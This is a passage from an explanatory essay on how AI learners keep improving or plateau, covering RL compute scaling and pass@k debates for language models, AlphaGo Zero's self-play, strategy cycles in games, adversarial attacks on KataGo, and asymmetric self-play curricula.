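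*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) observes that designing many tasks is relatively easy, but deciding which ones to train on is harder. Without further assumptions, the only way to find out whether a task is useful is to try it, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. Jiang calls finding the most useful next task "the problem problem". A person can do this for the learner, or the learner can choose or write its own tasks, as in premise 3. So even an environment with unlimited material may stop being useful in practice if the way of drawing tasks from it is fixed.

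Premise 2 is harder to defend for the real world, partly because the real world isn't fixed. Websites change and companies release new products, so an assistant that works on the web keeps meeting situations that didn't exist when its training began.

Many physical tasks also have degrees of success. A robot that falls after three steps has done better than one that falls after two, and it can learn from the difference long before it can cross a room. The calculations with p cover only tasks that a learner either passes or fails, and Aphale and Liu leave partial credit to future work. But partial credit can also leave a learner stuck. A robot rewarded for distance might learn to throw itself forward, after which every small change towards walking lowers its score. Jiang and colleagues point out that this can happen even when rewards are frequent.

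A learner can also try to predict what it will observe next. The next observation is the right answer, much as a demonstration is, so the learner gets a signal even if it never succeeds at anything. This could keep it learning for a very long time. But predicting what happens when people build bridges is different from being able to build one, and the learner would still have to find out which of its own actions work.

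Practice in the physical world is also slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. For these reasons, Jiang and colleagues write, researchers usually train reinforcement learners in simulators, which can produce billions of samples in a few hours. But a simulator can only produce the kinds of situation its designers built into it, so the original limitation returns.

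## How far training on a fixed problem set has carried language models

If premise 2 is right, a language model that keeps practising on the same problems should improve for a while and then level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, at a scale few research groups can afford. They took about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, held back 1,000 for testing, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on repeated passes through the rest.

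Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour of work by one of the processors used to train AI models), and all their experiments together took more than 400,000. They report that DeepSeek also spent 100,000 GPU-hours, on a different type of processor, on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero.

### The shape of the curve

Khatri and colleagues describe the model's progress with an S-shaped curve called a *sigmoid*:

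R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R(C) is the solve rate on the test problems, and R₀ is the solve rate at the start. A is the *asymptote*, a ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, the best fit had an asymptote of 0.645, a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. With these numbers, the formula gives the share of the total gain that the model has made at each point:

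| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 99% |

The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore bought less than 5% of the total gain.

The model stopped improving while it was still failing more than a third of its attempts, so it had not solved everything. It may have run out of problems it could learn from, as premise 2 predicts, but it may also have memorised the training answers or reached the limit of what a small network can learn.

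The asymptote is also an extrapolation, because no run reaches it. A sigmoid always has a ceiling, so fitting one to the data can't show that a ceiling exists. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of the same run, it gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out more of the early data lowered this to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times and correctly predicted the second half of the run. This is good evidence for the sigmoid, but it covers only one doubling of compute.

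A short training run can look the same whether or not a plateau is coming. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a curve that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute brings the same gain. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs and could hardly tell the curves apart. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened out as the sigmoid predicted.

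### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one thing at a time to see what affected the asymptote. They estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 from three repeats of their standard recipe.

| Training run | Asymptote | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Much larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |
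| Mathematics and code together (mathematics score) | 0.595 | 2,896 |

Allowing the model to write longer answers raised the ceiling on performance, but training took more than four times as long to reach half the gain. A researcher who stopped early would therefore have chosen the wrong setting.

The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This suggests that the plateau depended on network size, not just on the problem set. However, the larger model also had more knowledge before this training began, so its higher peak performance doesn't prove that it learned more from these problems.

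Some technical choices had surprisingly large effects. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. The loss function, which is the formula that turns rewards into updates, also mattered a lot. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards, mainly changed the speed of learning. But the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them left the asymptote about the same.

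How well a loss function works also depends on the task. CISPO, the loss function that Khatri and colleagues recommend, came last of three methods when Bailey and colleagues trained a theorem prover on 3,323 fixed problems. The prover underwent *entropy collapse*, in which a policy narrows until it gives nearly the same answer every time.

Training can also break down before it reaches a plateau. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, one widely used recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers ran over the length limit. A poor final score may therefore come from a flaw in the method, even if the model could still learn much more from the tasks.

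### New ability or more reliable ability

When a model's average score rises, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

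1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is over 99%. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so its score is 60% however many attempts it gets. The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the untrained model does better with 18 or more.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. All scores are percentages:

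| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became almost three times as reliable on new problems, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five points. It may also have memorised some of the training problems, since after step 150 its single-attempt score rose by 16 points on those but only 3 on the new ones.

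On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, the untrained model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the gap, because when Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, they found that both models had at least one solution with valid reasoning for most of them. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the untrained model's didn't close the gap.

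Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. Their evidence that it reduces the range of problems a model can solve is weaker after short training. When they compared six reinforcement learning methods at that stage, three ended slightly above the untrained model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did on an easier test. The range of problems the models could solve had hardly changed in either direction.

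Liu and colleagues made the main reply with ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model discovered solution strategies beyond those of the starting model. It also rivalled larger models on some tests. Liu's team took several measures to stop the policy from narrowing, including periodic resets and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version.

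ProRL differed from Yue and colleagues' experiments in the length of training, the variety of tasks, the starting model and the safeguards against narrowing. The comparison can't show which of these explains the different results.

### Where the dispute stands

Experiments from 2026 have found both gains and losses in coverage, sometimes in the same model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, its pass@1 rose and its pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a task outside its training that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Coverage generally grows most where the starting model solves few problems, which Cheng and colleagues say is consistent with ProRL.

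*What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, based on a single run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Given the BoxNet result, this conclusion is too strong as a general claim.

The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from as well as the task. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a model that had only learned to predict text. When the model had first learned to copy worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. The paper suggests that this model had less left to discover because it had already seen the solutions.

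A model can also learn to solve many new problems and lose the ability to solve many others without changing the total number it can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable during training, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems it had previously been able to solve.

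A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it does fail, and training then raises its solve rate to one in ten, the problem appears to go from impossible to easy, although the model could already solve it occasionally.

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 16 answers from the trained model with those in 16 from the untrained model on each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's answers to the same question. For example, in one programming problem, all 16 of the untrained model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster search. These strategies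 weren't necessarily new to the model, because a strategy that the untrained model uses 5% of the time will be missing from all 16 of its answers about 44% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that training can change pass@k just by changing how often a learner uses strategies it already has. Pass@k rises when training favours rare strategies that work on the test problems, and falls when training suppresses strategies needed to solve them.

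*Select and Improve* (2026) tested the role of existing strategies more directly by controlling which ones a model knew. It used arithmetic problems that a model could solve by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Models first learned one or both strategies on problems with two to five steps, and were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for models that knew only the forward strategy and about 50% for those that knew only the backward one. Models that knew both did better because they could learn which to use on each kind of problem.

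In these experiments, models with one strategy learned to apply it to longer problems but didn't invent the other. More reliable steps can still let models solve much longer problems, and it makes little practical difference whether a long solution counts as a new ability.

The same ambiguity applies to Go. A program that plays at random has a tiny chance of playing any winning game, so in a sense AlphaGo Zero only became more likely to make moves it could already make. Yue and colleagues accept that random text would also contain a correct proof after an astronomical number of attempts. The more useful test is whether training can make useful behaviour common when it was previously far too rare to find, as self-play did in Go. Yue and colleagues suggest that this is harder for language models because there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, and a model that strays far from what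 it learned in pre-training usually produces nonsense.

The dispute has therefore narrowed. Reinforcement learning can increase the range of problems that a model solves in a realistic number of attempts, especially where the model rarely succeeded before training. On familiar mathematics, it more often makes the model more reliable but somewhat reduces that range. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and predicts new behaviour mainly near the limit of what the starting model can do.

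For problems well beyond that edge, outside help can make a large difference. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In a second version, a teacher model supplied worked solutions to only 20 problems in each of three rounds, chosen from those near or beyond the limit of what the learner could solve in 256 attempts. Average pass@256 was then 9.8 points higher than before training. The learners therefore had room to improve, but they needed demonstrations to do it. Finding suitable problems also took a lot of computation, with up to 768 attempts at each problem in every round.

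### Adding more environments

Developers can respond to a plateau by adding problems in new subjects. Khatri and colleagues tested this by training a model on mathematics and code together (see the table of asymptotes). The model improved steadily at both, but adding code did not raise its asymptote in mathematics, which was 0.595, within the margin of error of the 0.610 it reached without code.

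Cheng and colleagues found that varying the training problems had less predictable effects. Adding 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems made the model better at programming, but not at every other kind of task. It also reversed the direction in which training changed pass@1024 on a set of programming competition problems. The effects of training also depended on the starting model. After Qwen and Google's Gemma trained on the same mathematics problems, one improved while the other got worse on many tasks outside mathematics.

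Both experiments compare one subject with two, so they provide little evidence about how gains would grow from ten environments to a thousand. ProRL offers more encouraging evidence for variety, but it also trained for longer and took steps to prevent narrowing. If skills mostly stay within the subject in which a model learned them, developers will need at least one environment for every kind of work they want it to do, but a modest number may be enough if skills transfer widely.

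A program that generates a huge number of problems can still be a fixed environment. A short script, for example, could write a billion different algebra exercises and calculate the answers, but a model that has learned the general method will solve nearly all of them and learn little from further practice.

A language model that writes problems can run into the same limit. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training their problem-writing model but let it keep writing new theorems, the solver quickly learned all it could from them.

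Environments that differ in kind, such as the 3D worlds that Leibo and colleagues described, take much more work to build, and each one also needs a checker that doesn't accept wrong answers. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out that training data from experts is expensive, that its marginal cost rises quickly as datasets grow, and that there are only so many experts. The same limits probably apply to environments, because few of the people who can write a school algebra problem can write a research-level problem that challenges a model and has an answer a program can check.

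Adding environments can keep a model improving after it has learned what it can from the old ones, but each addition only delays the next plateau. If a new set of tasks provides useful practice for a month, people have to supply another set every month, and the tasks have to get harder as the model improves.

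## How an improving opponent keeps a game hard

If a learner's opponent improves as fast as the learner does, the game stays hard without anyone supplying harder tasks. The best evidence for this is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which started with random moves and became much stronger than any earlier program by playing against itself.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program with a single neural network. For any position, the network produces a probability p for every move and a value v, its forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Both outputs are meaningless before training.

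The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations of the game in 1,600 short simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

Q is the average value of the positions this move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

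Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 100 simulations, the search has tried them 60, 30 and 10 times, and their average values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If c is 1, their scores are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.58, so the next simulation tries the third move. If its average value stays high, that move might receive 80% of the simulations by the end, although the network gave it a probability of only 20%.

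The program then plays one of the moves that the search tried most. For the first 30 moves of a game it chooses in proportion to the number of tries, which makes the games more varied, and after that it plays the most-tried move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The network then trains on positions from the most recent 500,000 games to reduce this loss (leaving out a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large):

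loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the actual result, +1 or −1, so the first part measures the error in the forecast. The search gives move a the probability π(a), so the second part is the same cross-entropy that a learner minimises when it copies human experts. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by copying an expert, but the expert is its own search, which improves whenever the network does.

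After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55%, it replaces that network and generates the next self-play games in batches of 25,000. An equally good network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games before it started self-play and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

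Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human player's move in 60.4% of test positions, more than AlphaGo Zero did, and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an improving opponent, because AlphaGo Zero also learned by copying a search and had a growing supply of games.

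Search raised the final program's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the program learns "from the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". Playing an equal opponent keeps the games close, but the search finds the better moves for the network to learn.

This kind of search needs a way to work out the result of any sequence of moves. AlphaGo Zero could do this because it had the exact rules of Go. Its successor AlphaZero used the same approach to learn chess and shogi, which also have exact rules. A program that negotiates contracts would have no such rules for predicting how the other side will respond.

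### The signal from an equal opponent

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain mathematically why an equal opponent is useful. If players' results follow the Elo model, the chance that a player with rating f beats one with rating g is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f − g)))

where α sets the scale. This is the same curve that describes a learner's solve rate on a pass-or-fail task, with the difference in rating in place of the logit. The learning signal is therefore again proportional to p(1 − p), which falls as the learner gets ahead of its opponent:

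| Learner's lead in Elo points | Chance of winning | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 1,446 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

The last row shows the gap between the final AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee. If AlphaGo Zero had practised only against AlphaGo Lee, it would eventually have lost about one game in 4,000, and each game would then have provided about a thousandth of the signal of a game against an equal opponent. Its lead over a copy of itself is always zero, so the signal in this model stays at its maximum however good the program becomes.

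### The ceiling that the rules set

The Elo model leaves out draws and assumes that a better player is always possible, but noughts and crosses has both draws and perfect play. Two perfect players are evenly matched, but they always draw, so every game earns them the same reward of 0 and they have nothing to learn from it.

The same thing happens in any game of this type at a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a way of playing that does at least as well as any opponent on average. A learner that has reached one can't gain by changing how it plays against its own copy. A child can reach one in noughts and crosses. Go has too many positions for anyone to compute perfect play, so AlphaGo Zero may have stopped well short of it.

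A player at an equilibrium may still have something to learn about weaker opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing among the three options at random with equal probability guarantees an even result on average, but it does no better against someone who always plays rock, whom a more observant player would beat every time. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if a game had a move that always forced a draw, an unbeatable strategy would be trivial to find, but the other strategies and counter-strategies would still be worth discovering.

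### When beating the last version isn't progress

AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network whenever a new one beat it. This leads to steady improvement only if a player that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game *transitive* if each player has a single skill rating and the difference between two ratings determines the result. In such a game, a new version that beats the latest one has a higher rating than every earlier version, so it beats them too.

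In self-play, a learner can keep beating its previous version without getting better at the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock could switch to paper to beat its earlier self, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The fourth version would be identical to the first, yet the learner would have a perfect record against its previous version for as long as training lasted.

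Cycles like this are harder to see in more complicated games. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide the same number of coins among several areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and the player with more areas wins the game. With ten coins and three areas, 5–1–4 beats 4–4–2, and 3–2–5 beats 5–1–4. But 4–4–2 beats 3–2–5, so a learner that keeps switching to whichever of the three beats its current choice will return to where it started.

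Most games combine both patterns. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part, which depends only on skill, and a cyclic part, in which each player's advantages over some opponents exactly balance its disadvantages against others. Suppose Anna's skill alone would give her a 60% chance of beating Ben, but Ben's style counters hers and raises his chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Ben then wins 70% of their games, although Anna is more skilful. A learner that copied Ben to beat Anna would get worse against most other players.

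Balduzzi and colleagues compared ordinary self-play with three methods that keep a population of players and train new ones against a mixture of them. Each method had the same training budget. Judged by its final player alone, self-play did worst both in Colonel Blotto and in a related game in which players compete for customers. When the researchers counted all the players it had produced, self-play still came last in the customer game but slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto. So in Blotto, much of the problem was that self-play discarded useful earlier players.

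The most successful method trained each good player only against opponents that it already beat or tied with. The usual alternative is to train each player against opponents that beat it. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, rock would then practise against paper and become more like scissors, and if all three did this, the population would lose its variety. Both games are highly cyclic, so these results don't show how serious the problem is in chess or Go.

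### Spinning tops and populations

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that in the games people like to play, strategies beat each other in cycles mainly among weaker players. They picture all possible strategies in a game as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because mediocre players can have many different styles, each with its own weaknesses. Towards the top, style matters less, and the more skilful player usually wins.

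"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain very long cycles of strategies at middle levels of skill, with each strategy beating the next and the last beating the first. Noughts and crosses has a cycle of 47 strategies, and Go has one of at least 2^1000. In the proof, players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves. In Go, for example, they could do this by placing stones on one half of the board while either side could still win. Each player could then follow a list of which opponents to beat and which to lose to, so any pattern of results is possible.

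Czarnecki and colleagues accept that nobody plays Go like this, so the proof doesn't show how often a learner will run into cycles in practice. For that, they rely on an analysis of nine real games, and they report finding the spinning-top shape in all of them. But such an analysis can miss cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a strategy that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that the sample only partly covers. For example, a sample with rock and paper but not scissors would look perfectly ordered by skill.

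If the picture is right, having to beat several opponents at once can get a learner out of a cycle. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that beats the other three, a learner that only has to beat its last version can cycle through the original three forever. If it keeps rock, paper and scissors as opponents and accepts a new strategy only if it beats all of them, the only new strategy it can accept is the fourth option.

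Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this works in general if the population is at least as large as the lowest level of skill it occupies. A level contains all the strategies that are linked by cycles. The condition is easier to meet near the top, where levels are small, but a level in the middle of Go might contain more strategies than any computer could store. In theory, this is another reason to begin with human demonstrations, since they could start a learner above the largest levels. Yet AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, according to Silver and colleagues, improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested. The cycles in Go therefore don't seem to have been much of an obstacle.

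Populations are more clearly useful in games such as StarCraft II, where players can't see everything their opponents are doing and have to guess, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained in a league that contained many earlier versions of its players, along with *exploiters*, which trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. OpenAI's wrestling robots also became less dependent on particular opponents when they trained against several. The disadvantage is that a league has to train many players to produce one good one.

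### How a weak player beats KataGo

According to the spinning-top picture, a superhuman Go program should be close to the narrow top, where weaker players can't beat it. Another reason for optimism is that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, which learned by the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

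Wang and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could look up how KataGo's network would respond in any position, but they couldn't see its parameters. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker beat it in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely.

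The researchers then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour per move.

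The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. A human expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would normally beat anyone.

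This is a problem for the claim that cycles largely disappear among very strong players. The claim may still hold close to perfect play, since a perfect player would easily beat the attacker, and KataGo may be much further below that level than its record suggested. But in that case, the evidence people usually have, that a program beats every human professional, is poor evidence that it has got past the cycles.

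The weakness probably survived because both players in self-play shared it. If both copies rate an endangered ring of stones as safe, neither is likely to attack one, and the games contain few examples that would correct the error. Search may not correct it either, because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. Each copy still wins about half its games, so the win rate doesn't reveal the problem. Self-play always gave KataGo an evenly matched opponent, but the games covered too few of the situations that an unfamiliar opponent could create.

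KataGo's developer suggested another possible explanation, that the type of neural network may judge the safety of stones from local patterns that don't work for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network. It reached the level of top humans but had the same weakness. They therefore consider self-play itself a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent that reasons in exactly the same way may discourage exploration.

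KataGo's developer also tried to correct the weakness by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but whenever researchers trained attackers further against the improved program, they found a new version of the attack that worked. Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns adapting to each other for nine rounds. The table gives the results of newly trained attackers against each defence. All the results come from Wang and colleagues or Tseng and colleagues except the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article about the same research.

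| Defended program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks still involved a ring of stones, but they differed in details such as the ring's size or the shape of the stones inside it. An amateur who understands the danger can deal with all of these variations, whereas KataGo seems to have learned about each one separately. One attacker also found a different kind of trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

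The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, an attacker trained from an earlier starting point won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any particular attack took little computing power, while finding new attacks to practise against took 18 times as much. They suggest that more efficient ways to find attacks, or training methods based on populations, might eventually fix the remaining weaknesses. However, a population could still share a weakness if none of its members ever tried to capture a large ring.

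### Hide-and-seek

In Go, two players of equal strength have equal chances of winning, apart from the small effect of who moves first. In games where the two sides have different roles, equally skilled players may not have equal chances. In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which teams of simulated hiders and seekers played hide-and-seek in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

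At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. After the hiders started locking the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Finally, the hiders learned to lock everything before the seekers could get to it. Leibo and colleagues call a sequence like this, in which each side's progress creates a new challenge for the other, an *autocurriculum*.

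The sequence took hundreds of millions of games. No major new strategy followed the last one, probably because seekers can't do much once every object is locked, and hiders have little reason to change when they already win. Alternatively, the seekers may have had an answer they never found. Either way, longer training was not enough, and the researchers would probably have had to add new objects or rules to get new behaviour. An improving opponent can find challenges the designers didn't think of, such as riding on boxes, but only ones the environment allows.

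### Whether games teach language models to reason

A language model's skill at a game is of limited use unless it carries over to other tasks, as premise 5 requires. To test this, *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The games are text-based and last several turns. The result of each game provides the reward, so nobody has to write worked solutions or grade the model's reasoning. According to *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on this research, *SPIRAL* showed that rewards from games can improve a model's reasoning more generally.

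A plausible explanation for such a benefit is that playing a card game well requires a model to consider several possibilities and estimate how likely each one is, which is also useful in mathematics. But the model can also win by learning facts that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* gives the example of "King beats Queen". The reward for winning is the same in both cases, so training strengthens whatever reasoning came before a win.

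*Stratagem* tries to solve this by giving more weight to games in which the model's reasoning is general and adapts as the game develops. It reports strong transfer to mathematics, general reasoning and programming, with notable gains on competition-level problems. This may be a real improvement, but it gives up part of what made self-play attractive. The rules of a game can determine who won, but something else has to judge whether an argument would be useful in algebra.

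Another possible response is to use many more games. *GameSmith* (2026) generates new games automatically and compares them with the three games used in *SPIRAL*. The model first learns from a teacher model's reasoning about the games, then plays against itself. A better final score might come entirely from copying the teacher, so *GameSmith* tests whether self-play improves on the model that has only learned from the teacher.

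*GameSmith* also includes comparisons that could show whether and why games help. One model trains on reasoning data unrelated to games. If it improved as much as a model trained on games, games would have no special value. Another trains on the games with the teacher's reasoning removed. If removing the reasoning made no difference, any benefit would have to come from the moves. *GameSmith* varies the number of types of game separately from the number of games played, since a model may learn less from a thousand games of the same kind than from a hundred of different kinds.

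The main measure is the average score on 13 tests, including five in mathematics, with four attempts at each question. This can show whether practice at games makes a model more accurate on other tasks, but four attempts are too few to determine whether the model has also learned to solve problems it previously could not.

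## How a learner can set its own tasks

An improving opponent keeps a game hard, but most tasks, such as writing a program or finding the way out of a maze, have no opponent. For a learner to practise these tasks at the edge of its ability, as premise 3 requires, something has to keep finding new ones for it.

For each task, a proposer must produce a starting situation, a goal and a way to check whether the solver has reached it. In a checkers problem, for example, the starting situation is a position, the goal might be to win within five moves, and the rules of the game provide the check. The goal may be impossible, or the check may accept a wrong answer. Even a task without these faults teaches the solver nothing if it always or never succeeds.

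### Alice and Bob

A proposer can avoid many of these errors by acting the task out. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) uses two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice moves around and changes things, then stops. Bob must undo what Alice did or, if the researchers can reset the world, repeat it. Either way, Bob's goal is a state that Alice has already been in, and checking his success only requires comparing his final state with it.

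When Bob has to repeat what Alice did, the task is always possible because Alice has just done it. Alice doesn't need to be skilled, since a new state she reaches by luck gives Bob a task just as well as one she planned to reach. The version in which Bob undoes what Alice did works only where actions are reversible, so it would suit moving furniture better than cooking.

Both rewards depend on time:

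R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a constant that keeps these rewards on the same scale as any others in training. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps that Alice left unused. For an episode of at most 80 steps, with γ = 1, the rewards look like this:

| Task | t_A | t_B | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
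| Bob is as fast as Alice | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Bob is slower | 10 | 25 | 15 | −25 |
| Short task, Bob fails | 10 | 70 | 60 | −70 |
| Long task, Bob fails | 30 | 50 | 20 | −50 |

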